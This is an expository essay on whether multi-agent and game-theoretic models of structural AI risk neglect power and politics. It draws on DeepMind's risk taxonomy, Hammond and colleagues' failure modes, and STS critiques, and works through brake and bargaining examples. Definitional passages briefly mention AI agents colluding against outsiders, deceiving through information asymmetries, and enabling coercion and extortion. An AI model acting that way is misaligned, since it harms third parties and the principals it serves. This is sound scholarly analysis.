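# Do multi-agent models of AI risk leave out politics? The critique and the replies

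## What is structural AI risk, and why is it described as a multi-agent problem?

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises from incentives, institutions and interactions, and that changing one person or one AI system would not have prevented. A familiar comparison is an arms race, which can be dangerous even if no state wants a war, and where replacing one general would barely change the danger. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, increasingly describe such risks as the result of interactions among agents, which may be people, firms, states or AI systems. Each agent has objectives, information and available actions. Scholars in sociology and neighbouring fields object that this multi-agent framing turns questions of power and political choice into technical ones. The dispute depends on a few terms from social science and game theory,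 which the two sides do not always use in the same way.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI to do harm (for instance by forging video or automating fraud), and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies at that step, such as deterring the criminal or finding a more careful engineer. But the chain of causes is often much longer. A technology can work as designed, be used by people who mean well, and still change a situation so that somebody makes a dangerous choice.

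Their fullest example is the crash in early 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Although commentators first blamed the car's vision system, on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but the career pressures inside the firm and the market pressures outside it would have remained.

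In that case existing pressures made an AI system more dangerous, but AI can also change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after a first attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missile launchers, a government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

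Both examples raise the question of whether the danger would have fallen if one agent had behaved differently. For a lone criminal or a careless engineer, the answer is yes. The structural perspective starts from situations where the answer is roughly no, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressure. The two authors remark that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

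They took the word "structure" from social scientists, who use it for the circumstances people act in and contrast it with agency, the choices people make. They also wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy, because such scholars had spent careers studying how segregation, climate change or war can come about without anyone necessarily intending it. After discussing autonomous weapons, they wrote that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one". But their account was also strategic from the start. They described structure rather narrowly, as the "environment and incentives" of a situation, and rested their hopes on the mutual gains that rivals can make by cooperating.

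*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, describes structure as primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular danger.

### Google DeepMind's definition

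By 2025, the structural perspective had become one category of AI risk among several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or outdoes nearly all skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four overlapping areas of risk. In misuse, a user intends the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks are harms from "multi-agent dynamics", involving several people, organisations or AI systems, that no one could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. A diagram gives each area a key driver, including an adversarial user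 for misuse, a complex world for mistakes, and "Incentives, culture, etc." for structural risks.

Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which keeps the 2019 what-if question almost unchanged but now uses it to decide which risks count as structural. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe have the facts right, leaving the emergency brake on would have prevented the Uber crash. Because the brake is one system's safety control, the crash on its own would then not be a structural risk in DeepMind's sense, even though it is the main example of the structural perspective. But no single safety control could remove the pressure on Uber or a rival to make the same trade-off again.

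Further on, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks a little differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. For example, people may lose a sense of achievement as machines do more of their work, AI systems may gradually take over political and economic responsibilities, inequality may grow, and surveillance may help dictatorships last.

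After defining the category, they set it aside because it is much bigger than the others, each risk in it may need its own approach, and an AI developer is badly placed to help with risks that often require new norms or institutions. They add that deciding what counts as a solution may call for "a broader political discussion", though they expect better alignment techniques to make solutions easier to carry out once they are chosen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, also sets structural risks aside, as "not a design target" of its risk list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does include a similar category alongside misuse and malfunctions. It calls these systemic risks, meaning harms that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

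*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts, makes a point similar to DeepMind's about developers. It argues that the actors whom the experts held most responsible for dealing with AI risks have "structural reasons not to act" unless somebody constrains them from outside, because competition discourages precaution while users and the wider public bear the harm. The paper infers this more from the economics of moral hazard than from the survey. Its wording shows how readily "structural" has come to mean "due to incentives".

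### A game in one table

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to analyze incentives. One of its basic questions is what happens if one party changes course while the others don't. This is the what-if question again, which probably partly explains why researchers describe structural risk in terms of agents.

A game, in this sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Adding a second firm to the Uber story makes it a game. Suppose two firms test self-driving cars, and each either keeps a sensitive emergency brake on or switches it off for a smoother ride. The payoffs here are made up. The first number in each pair is firm A's payoff, the second is firm B's, and higher is better.

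| | B keeps the brake on | B switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the brake on | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A switches it off | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its brake on, A does better by switching its own off (4 rather than 3), because A's cars then look smoother than B's. If B switches off, A still does better by switching off (1 rather than 0), because otherwise only A's cars look too cautious. B faces the same payoffs, so both switch off and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 each they would get by keeping their brakes on. A firm that turns its brake back on alone drops from 1 to 0, and its rival's cars stay as dangerous as before. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice, and they call the game the prisoner's dilemma.

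The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The outcome (1, 1) is not on the frontier, because moving to (3, 3) helps both firms. The outcome (3, 3) is on the frontier. So are (4, 0) and (0, 4), although they are unequal, because any move away from either leaves the firm with 4 worse off.

This game is mixed-motive because the firms' interests partly overlap and partly diverge. If the two firms' payoffs were equal in every cell, it would be a common-interest game, and their only problem would be coordinating on the best cell. If the two payoffs added up to the same total in every cell, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money, it would be a constant-sum game. One player's gain would then always be the other's loss, so every outcome would lie on the frontier.

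### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied this vocabulary to AI at length. Its 44 authors come from universities, research institutes and AI companies, and write mainly from a technical perspective, which they acknowledge is limited. They focus on AI agents that act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. They argue that even if every agent is faithful to its principal, principals with diverging interests can still come into conflict through their agents. Shah and colleagues also address this problem, in a footnote that classes most failures to align many AI systems with many people as structural risks.

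Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three modes, according to whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Two players who win or lose as a team may share an objective, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not, since only one of them can have it. To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both models were meant to let the vehicle through, but they had learned incompatible ways of doing it. The researchers expect such problems to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and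 at reasoning about one another.

They are less hopeful about conflict, which greater capability may make worse. They define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, which includes war, lawsuits, overfishing and a race to the bottom on legislation. One of their examples is a 2024 experiment in which Piatti and colleagues had language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

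Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers jointly hold prices above the competitive level at their customers' expense.

The seven risk factors are mechanisms that can bring these failures about, largely whatever the agents' exact incentives:

- Information asymmetries: one party knows what another does not, which can wreck a bargain or reward deception.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents or in their connections can alter the behaviour of the whole network.
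- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of developers and users, can favour undesirable traits such as aggression.
- Destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to one another can fall into runaway feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: parties that cannot make believable promises miss gains that both would have had.
- Emergent agency: a group of harmless systems can acquire goals or abilities that no member has.
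- Multi-agent security: many connected agents open new routes of attack.

Most of the harms that writers call structural would count as conflict in this scheme, because rival firms and rival states do not have identical preferences. Hammond and colleagues doubt that even two teammates often have them. The brake game is a case of conflict, although nobody in it fights. So when critics complain that safety researchers reduce politics to "miscoordination", they are using the word loosely, for any outcome that all the parties could have improved on together. "Coordination failure" is a safer term for this, since it covers both miscoordination and conflict. "Conflict" ordinarily means any clash of interests, but in the report it requires an outcome that some party could have improved on at nobody's expense, so a quarrel over who gets what does not qualify by itself.

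### The vocabulary of the critics

The critics draw instead on science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how technologies and social orders shape each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe came close to its premise when they wrote that AI would both shape its environment and be shaped by it, though they mainly had a competitive environment in mind.

A sociotechnical analysis treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. The term is now widely used, and Hammond and colleagues call many multi-agent risks inherently sociotechnical, but using it does not commit anyone to game theory. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on research into past disasters and treats organisational and social practices in AI development as hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, even before any harm has happened. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*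 (2026) makes the related argument that AI developers may drift toward failure without negligence or malice, and may do so while completing every safety procedure they have, because the drift works through those procedures. Both explanations are recognisably structural, but they look for the structure in how organisations work, whereas the brake game includes only two firms and their payoffs.

Depoliticization means presenting an issue as settled by expertise or necessity when it is open to collective choice and dispute. For example, a finance minister depoliticizes a spending cut by calling it simple arithmetic. Critics of the multi-agent framing say that safety researchers do the same.

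## What exactly do the critics claim?

No single publication seems to make the whole case against multi-agent research on AI safety, so anyone making it has to borrow from writers who were addressing other questions. The most careful arguments are about fair machine learning and foreign aid, and people who criticise AI safety directly mostly object to its technical focus in general. *Unsafe at any AUC* and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, both from 2026, criticise developers' own practices. Any of these arguments may fail when extended to multi-agent models, even where the original was sound.

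The complaint that such models leave out politics also combines at least four claims, which the game of the two car firms and their emergency brakes can illustrate. The first is omission. The only players are the firms, so the game leaves out the pedestrian whom a car might hit and the city that let the cars onto its streets. The second is distortion, because what the game does include may change in meaning. Road safety counts in the table only as far as it affects the firms, so the "better" outcome of 3 each is better for them, whatever it means for anyone else. The third claim is about the agenda. The table makes it easy to think of remedies such as a fine for switching off the brake or a pact between the firms, but it gives nobody a reason to ask whether the firms should test on public roads at all. The fourth is closure, in which the city council may come to think that there is nothing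 left to argue about once both brakes are on.

A model can leave out politics without closing off political debate, so the first of these charges can be true when the second is false. For example, the council could study the game and then hold a furious public debate about road testing.

### Omission

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of what goes wrong when researchers treat a technology as separate from its surroundings, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They criticize fair machine learning, the attempt to build algorithms whose outputs satisfy some mathematical standard of fairness. They describe five mistakes, which they call traps, and blame the field's general method, since they consider most of the individual papers excellent on their own terms.

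The framing trap is modelling only part of the system that has to be fair. Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing if released before trial. The tool's designer may be able to guarantee that its recommendations treat two racial groups alike, but the judge decides whom to release. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each group, and the judge overrules a third of those recommendations for one group and none for the other. If the judge releases nobody else, the release rates are 40 and 60 per cent, so the court treats the groups differently even though the tool does not.

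With AI agents, the same mistake would be to test whether negotiating agents strike good bargains with one another and to ignore the managers who approve, rewrite or reject those bargains. But multi-agent research is in a better position here than fair machine learning was. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary of the analysis wide enough to include people and institutions, including local incentives and reward structures. Adding a rival firm and a market to the story of one car's disabled brake partly follows that advice. Multi-agent work therefore doesn't ignore society, and the omission claim has to be about which people, and which aspects of them, the models include.

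*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the idea of abstraction traps to AI safety. It argued that the field considered society mainly where humanity's survival was at stake, and asked whether an AI agent's objective matched those of the relevant humans or of humanity as a whole. Treating humanity as a single party leaves out disagreement among people. This criticism applies less well to the later multi-agent work, since Hammond and colleagues write at length about principals who want different things.

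In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, Pratyusha Kalluri urged readers to ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. The essay addresses people who work on AI in general, but it also reveals a subtler gap in the brake game. The game's table fixes at the outset who the players are and what each can do. If a firm grew large enough to write the rules of road testing, it would change the table itself, and none of its cells represent that change.

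An omission claim is fairly easy to check against a particular model by looking at its players, actions and payoffs. Lists of topics are weaker evidence. Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality", roughly the worry that some people will have much better AI agents than others, among the ethical issues that multi-agent risks raise. They also acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the possible benefits of multi-agent systems, including more evenly distributed gains. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists inequality alongside misuse and loss of control. So researchers have not forgotten inequality, but refuting the omission claim would require an analysis in which a change in inequality, such as making one party richer, could change the predicted result.

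Even a real omission may be harmless. If pedestrians are added to the brake game as a third party and are safest when both brakes are on, the advice to the firms stays the same. But if both firms' first choice had been to have both brakes off, the two-firm table would have shown no problem, and leaving out the pedestrians would have hidden all the harm to them.

### Distortion

A model can include something and still misdescribe it. Selbst and colleagues call one version of this the formalism trap, and their main example is that fairness is partly a matter of procedure. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while an employer who fires her for another reason may not, though she loses her job either way. Similarly, under an American rule of thumb, a hiring test comes under suspicion if one group passes at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group.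 In law, this only begins the argument. The employer may reply that the test is job-related and necessary, and the applicant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. Computer scientists who turn the 80 per cent figure into a definition of fairness leave out this part of the legal process.

Mathematics also can't determine which of several rival definitions of fairness to use. ProPublica journalists criticized COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, by showing that its error rates differed across groups. The company behind it replied that the score was equally accurate across groups. Selbst and colleagues hold that the choice of measure depends on the social setting, for instance on whether a mistake means an extra interview for an employer or keeps somebody in jail.

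Payoffs can have the same limitation. Suppose workers at one plant accept a pay cut because they own part of the firm and want to save it, while workers at another accept the same cut because their employer has threatened to close the plant. If the final payoffs are equal, a table that records only those payoffs represents the two deals identically, and a researcher who counts agreements would count both as cooperation. A game theorist could distinguish them by recording what each side would have without a deal. The distortion therefore depends on what the modeller chooses to record and is not inherent in the mathematics.

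"Institution" is another word whose meaning may narrow. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) places itself near a long line of work that represents roles, permissions and norms as "computational objects". It also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and others that treats the alignment of many AI systems as mechanism design, the branch of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. In the study, rival firms each decide how much to produce, and a market without governance is compared to markets with either constitutional or executable governance. An institution in such an experiment is a set of rules that the experimenter can swap for another. A sociologist would usually also want to know who wrote the rules and whether the people living under them can change them. There is nothing wrong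 with the experiment, but it would be a mistake for policy advice to present a finding about sets of rules as a finding about institutions in the full sense.

The portability trap is using a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. Game theory is an especially portable tool. The experiment by Piatti and colleagues, for example, presented a fishing lake, a pasture and a right to pollute as three versions of one problem. But overfishing a lake mainly hurts others who fish there, while pollution often hurts people who have no permit to pollute and no say in who gets one.

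The ripple effect trap is to assume that a new technology leaves its surroundings unchanged. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness may push judges towards locking people up to protect the public and away from other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, simply because dangerousness has a number attached. Selbst and colleagues also cite Stephen Barley's study of two otherwise identical hospitals, where radiologists and technicians used new CT scanners in an existing struggle with each other. A multi-agent model makes the matching error when it fixes everybody's objectives in advance. Tenants who let AI agents negotiate their rent might change their minds about what a landlord can decently ask, and a model with fixed preferences could not show this.

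Critics can test for distortion by replacing each technical word in a study's conclusion with its definition. For example, "the agents cooperated" may become "the fish did not run out". The charge of distortion holds only if the reworded conclusion no longer supports the study's recommendation, which would mean the recommendation relied on the everyday sense of "cooperate", with its suggestion of willing partners.

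### Agenda

The fifth trap, solutionism, is overlooking that the best answer may involve no technology. A researcher who starts with a bail score and works outwards, adding first the judge and then the court, never asks whether to have a score. Selbst and colleagues mention one alternative, releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default, which would greatly reduce the need for a score. Multi-agent research often starts from a world in which AI agents already act for people and firms. A researcher could spend years improving how these agents bargain without asking whether anyone should hand the bargaining over to them.

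Anthropologists of foreign aid have studied this kind of narrowing among people who mean well. Ferguson (1994), in *The anti-politics machine*, a book on Lesotho first published in 1990, argues that failed aid projects still have effects, such as enlarging the state bureaucracy and turning poverty and powerlessness into "technical" problems for experts. In a 2013 conversation with Gilman and Ticktin, published as *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, he warned against treating the experts' reports as bad anthropology. He thought the experts were very good at producing "usable objects", descriptions of the world to which an agency could attach a programme.

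Tania Murray Li, who worked on Indonesia, calls this "rendering technical", a phrase she adapted from the sociologist Nikolas Rose. In *Les engagements anthropologiques vis-à-vis du développement*, the French text of a lecture, Li (2014) explains that the available solution often shapes the diagnosis. If an agency can supply seeds and irrigation, it may well name low productivity as the cause of rural poverty and leave out lack of land, which is also a widely recognised cause but which better seeds cannot fix. When Li herself advised Canada's aid agency on land rights in Indonesia, she found that she had to choose a plausible intervention first and then collect the facts that supported it.

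Her main case, from *The Will to Improve* (2007), is a World Bank programme in Indonesia worth more than a billion dollars. The Bank's own anthropologists first studied village life in detail and concluded that the problem was poor planning, meaning corruption, secrecy and too little participation. The programme made villagers compete for infrastructure money, favoured proposals that helped the poor, and required each village to post the project budget on its meeting hall wall. It also tried to make corruption less profitable and riskier until it stopped being rational.

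Li (2006), in *Neo-Liberal Strategies of Government through Community*, stresses that the Bank set conditions instead of regulating conduct directly. A game theorist would recognise this approach as mechanism design. Li (2007), in *Governmentality*, quotes a description of this way of governing as arranging things so that "people, following only their own self-interest, will do as they ...".

Li objected that a road to the farms does nothing for a villager who has no farm, and that even a perfectly democratic planning meeting cannot help him if land and wages are not among the options. Meanwhile, elites with military backing kept taking customary land for mines, timber and plantations. Li did not accuse the Bank's staff of bad faith, and she accepted that they could not redistribute land. But when one of them told her that project documents were only words, she answered that without those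 words the billion dollars would never have reached Indonesia.

Her argument carries over to AI safety only if researchers describe problems in terms of the remedies they can supply, and money or policy follows those descriptions. If so, describing AI danger as bad incentives among agents would lead to better protocols, monitoring and incentives, and the ownership of computing power might be left out, as land was. The multi-agent literature contains some evidence against the first condition. Hammond and colleagues list liability rules and restrictions on development and deployment among the implications of their work, and engineers can supply neither.

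Critics have explicitly made the agenda claim about AI safety, but not about its multi-agent branch. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar of the Australian National University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, judged the "prevailing technical agenda" inadequate and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers. Governments were setting their research priorities at the time. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on large AI models, and the big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Later that year, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) objected that US Vice President Kamala Harris had anchored policy to "safe AI" even in a speech that gave weight to present harms.

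Lazar wanted to add to technical work, not replace it. In November 2023 he helped organise a two-day meeting that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports his conclusion that deep technical work should be paired with an equally robust understanding of "incentive structures and power relations". Multi-agent models are good at representing incentive structures, so his criticism would apply to them mainly on power relations.

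In 2024, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues tried to put such a combination into practice with the 15 research proposals in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They left out some ideas they had discussed, such as creating public institutions and changing corporate structures, because these did not involve new research. That rule is sensible for a research agenda, but it shows how a list of remedies can narrow even when nobody wants to protect existing corporate structures. The example is weak evidence for the agenda claim, because the paper is not built on multi-agent models and its proposals go beyond engineering to include liability law, support for whistleblowers, and public deliberation with real control over decisions about AI.

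Better evidence would have to be comparative. Researchers could describe the same problem to one group of officials as a game and to another as a dispute over ownership or rights, then see whether the groups choose different remedies. They could also compare what funders supported before and after the multi-agent framing spread. The claim would fail if both groups chose the same remedies, or if multi-agent researchers called for bans, taxes and changes of ownership about as often as their colleagues.

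### Closure

The term "closure" comes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how a new technology settles into an accepted form. At first, different social groups see different problems for it to solve. Closure comes when the relevant groups consider the problem solved, possibly because someone has redefined the problem to fit an existing solution. Selbst and colleagues fear that once designers agree that fairness is a mathematical property, they may consider a system fair because it contains a formula for fairness. A critic who wanted to extend this worry to multi-agent models would look for officials who think an AI race is resolved because the main rivals have found terms that suit them.

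Li describes a similar ambition in planning and law-making. Planners try to turn disputes about what counts as improvement, and who loses by it, into technical questions of efficiency and sustainability. But she doubts that they always succeed. She disagrees with Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow, who describe expertise as closed and self-confirming, so that failure becomes a reason for more expertise and people argue only about implementation. Li replies that programmes also raise expectations, contradict one another and fall short of their promises, all of which can give people grounds for a challenge. In Indonesia, for example, a technical device, the budgets on the meeting-hall walls, started a political fight. When a promised road remained unfinished, villagers could work out how much money somebody had stolen, and they organised to demand redress, although unequal power limited what they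 got.

The meaning of "safety" in AI remains unsettled. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on science and technology studies (STS) to argue that a system can be safe for everyone it affects only if citizens keep taking part in decisions about it. It proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after developers commit to particular values. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination among the harms that safety policy should address, with California's SB 1047, a bill aimed mainly at catastrophic harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy that the field has tended to treat as marginal. This range of views suggests that specialists and lawmakers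 have not settled on one meaning of safety, though it is less clear that the wider public has any say in the matter.

A wider scope doesn't guarantee an open debate either. In *Rendering Politics Legible in Development*, Venugopal (2022) describes how aid agencies accepted that they had neglected politics and, from the early 1990s, took up governance, participation and political analysis. Critics soon complained that the agencies had taken the politics out of governance. Venugopal thinks planners call something "technical" if they understand it and "political" if it might wreck the project for reasons they don't understand. When they study local politics, it becomes one more thing to manage. He traces depoliticization to several sources, including agencies' wish to look impartial and bureaucracies' need for standard procedures. Another source, the closest to the worry about game theory, is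 that economists long had words for only part of social life.

Whether closure has happened depends on what people do once an analysis is in circulation. The claim would gain support if a government refused a public hearing on the grounds that experts had settled the matter, or if opponents could get a reply only on questions of implementation. Disputes that continue, or that start because of the analysis, count against it. A paper full of equations is not by itself evidence of closure, especially if its writers state what the equations cannot settle. Curtis and colleagues, for instance, recommend formal methods for combining people's preferences but add that such methods cannot settle who has a say or how to measure and combine preferences.

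### Every analysis leaves something out

Defenders of multi-agent models can reply that all analysis abstracts, so leaving things out is not a fault in itself. Selbst and colleagues largely agree. They call abstraction essential to computer science and accept that a model of everything connected to a tool would lose the benefits of modelling. They ask only that modellers include at least one technical and one social element, and state where they have drawn the model's boundary.

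The critics' own disciplines also leave things out, and scholars of power criticize each other for it. Rose chose to study what authorities wanted to happen and set aside what did happen. Michel Foucault, whose work influenced much of the writing on depoliticization, defended a similar choice. He said he would not have used Jeremy Bentham's plan for an ideal prison to describe real prison life, but that such plans were worth studying because they had real effects. Li, who shares much of their outlook, complains that this approach leaves out what prisoners, guards and villagers do with the plans.

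The reply refutes the simplest form of the omission claim, that a model is defective because it leaves out power or distribution. A critic must also show that the missing element would change the answer, as the judge's choices change the release rates in the bail example. The reply is weaker against the distortion claim, which is about what the model includes. It barely addresses the agenda and closure claims, because an abstraction that is reasonable for one researcher's purpose can still do harm if funders pay for no other kind or a government treats it as settling the question.

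## Do the formal definitions leave out who gets what?

A definition is a good test of the omission claim because anyone can check what it covers. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" only for outcomes off the Pareto frontier, so an outcome on the frontier is never a conflict, however unequally the parties share the gains. If the two firms in the brake game moved from (3, 3) to (4, 0), firm B would lose its entire payoff, and the definition would give no reason to call that a failure.

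It is normal for such a standard to identify only waste, or unclaimed gains, and to leave the question of shares to another standard. But a list of ways AI agents can go wrong also needs a standard for shares if it is to cover people who lose out even when nothing is wasted.

### Where one side's gain is another's loss

Hammond and colleagues derive their three failure modes from a grid that has one empty cell, for constant-sum settings in which cooperation is desirable. They leave these settings out because cooperation in them cannot produce a joint gain. They later remark that zero-sum settings in the real world seem "relatively few and far between", whereas well-meaning people often end up in conflicts.

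They are probably right about whole situations. Even enemies at war share an interest in avoiding some of the destruction. Hammond and colleagues also point out that people tend to mistake negotiations for fights over a fixed pie, which makes agreement harder. Read makes a related argument about power itself in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*. He accepts that the zero-sum view is persuasive because conflict and inequality are so common, but argues that it cannot explain the mix of conflict and cooperation in political life.

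However, people can fight over shares in a situation that is not zero-sum. A landlord and a tenant both lose if the flat stands empty, so their situation is mixed-motive. But within the range of rents that both would accept, every dollar the landlord gains comes from the tenant. Quarrels over who gets what may therefore be very common even if zero-sum games are rare. Most of these quarrels take place in mixed-motive settings, which Hammond and colleagues study, so the empty cell matters less than it might seem to, and less than how they judge the results.

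### Dividing 100

Suppose, for example, that two firms, A and B, can earn 100 from a joint project, and their AI agents negotiate the split. If the talks fail, each firm can work with somebody else and earn 20. These fallback amounts are called disagreement points, or outside options.

One standard way to predict the split is the symmetric Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that A and B receive, and let *p* and *q* be their disagreement points. The solution is the split that makes this product as large as possible:

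(*a* − *p*) × (*b* − *q*)

Each bracket is what a firm gains by agreeing instead of walking away. If either firm gains nothing, the product is zero, and for a fixed total gain the product is largest when the two gains are equal. So if the firms are dividing a sum *T* and care only about the money, each gets its disagreement point plus half of what is left over:

*a* = *p* + (*T* − *p* − *q*) / 2  and  *b* = *q* + (*T* − *p* − *q*) / 2

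With 100 to divide and disagreement points of 20 each, 60 is left over, and each firm gets 20 + 30 = 50.

Now suppose that, before the talks, A signs an exclusive contract with B's only other possible partner, at no cost to itself. B's disagreement point drops to 0. That leaves 80 to split, so A gets 20 + 40 = 60 and B gets 0 + 40 = 40. The two firms still earn 100 between them, and B was never going to work with the other partner, because the deal with A was better. B loses 10 only because it would now earn nothing if the talks failed.

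A could also get rid of B's alternative with a lawsuit that delays the project and reduces the joint profit by 5, to 95. Subtracting A's disagreement point of 20 leaves 75, which the firms split equally, so A gets 57.5 and B gets 37.5.

| | A gets | B gets | Total | Efficiency loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm can walk away with 20 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A cuts B's alternative to 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
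| A cuts it to 0 and destroys 5 | 57.5 | 37.5 | 95 | 5 | 12.5 |

The exclusive contract causes no conflict in the technical sense, but the lawsuit does, because a 60–40 split would have left both firms better off. Yet of the 12.5 that B has lost, only 5 is efficiency loss, and the other 7.5 has gone to A. This result does not depend on Nash's formula. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rival rule, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, yields the same three splits here.

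The firms could end the conflict by dropping the lawsuit and sharing the 5 they save, which would leave them with 60 and 40. That means B would give in as soon as A threatened to sue. The settlement is efficient even though it leaves B with 10 less than it started with.

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the resources needed for coercion and extortion, and make both more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. If A's lawsuit destroyed 1 instead of 5, the efficiency loss would shrink to 1, but B would still lose 10.5. By the frontier test, the coercion would then be a much smaller failure, even though B would be hardly any better off.

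The 50–50 split may itself have been unfair. If B had won its alternative partner with a bribe, some people would welcome the move to 60–40. Real coercion also nearly always wastes something, so the frontier test would probably flag most real cases, though it would understate what the weaker party had lost.

### Which point on the frontier?

Political scientists have already argued about this in research on international regimes, meaning the principles, rules and procedures by which states govern some field. By about 1990, much of that research treated regimes as cures for market failure. On this view, states were stuck with an outcome that they all disliked, and better information and monitoring would help them escape it. Krasner objected in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that, in global communications, states had mostly disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier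 to choose. At any point on that frontier, no state can gain without another losing.

For example, suppose two states must each adopt one of two plans for sharing radio frequencies. If both adopt the first plan, the first state gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 2. If both adopt the second plan, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose different plans, their signals interfere and both get 0. By the frontier test, interference is a conflict and agreement on either plan is a success. But the state that gets 2 may care a good deal about which plan is adopted. If its rival first builds transmitters for the plan the rival prefers, and cannot cheaply move them, the state's best response is to adopt that plan too. *Theory of Moves*, a textbook chapter on games in which players look several moves ahead, shows that a game's outcome can depend on where play starts and on who has certain kinds of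 power.

Krasner compared four areas of communications. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. No regime formed, and the stronger states did as they pleased. In the allocation of the radio spectrum before the 1970s and telecommunications before the 1980s, states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone, and there was little conflict. New technologies then changed what states wanted and what they could do about it. Disputes became more intense, and relative bargaining power largely decided them.

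He concluded that explanations based on market failure "inevitably obscure issues of power". When everyone stands to gain, the problem looks like a technical one of finding the right arrangement, which leaves out how the gains are divided. In the example of the two firms, each has a disagreement point of 20, so any split between 80–20 and 20–80 leaves both at least as well off as they would be with no deal. A and B can work out that a deal is worth having, but that does not determine which of these splits they should choose.

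Four areas of one industry cannot show how common such disputes are, though scholars of climate policy now have a similar argument. Krasner also granted that states needed regimes to solve their coordination problems and would all have been worse off without them, so coordination still matters. But his evidence suggests that a researcher who looks only for waste can miss what the parties were fighting about.

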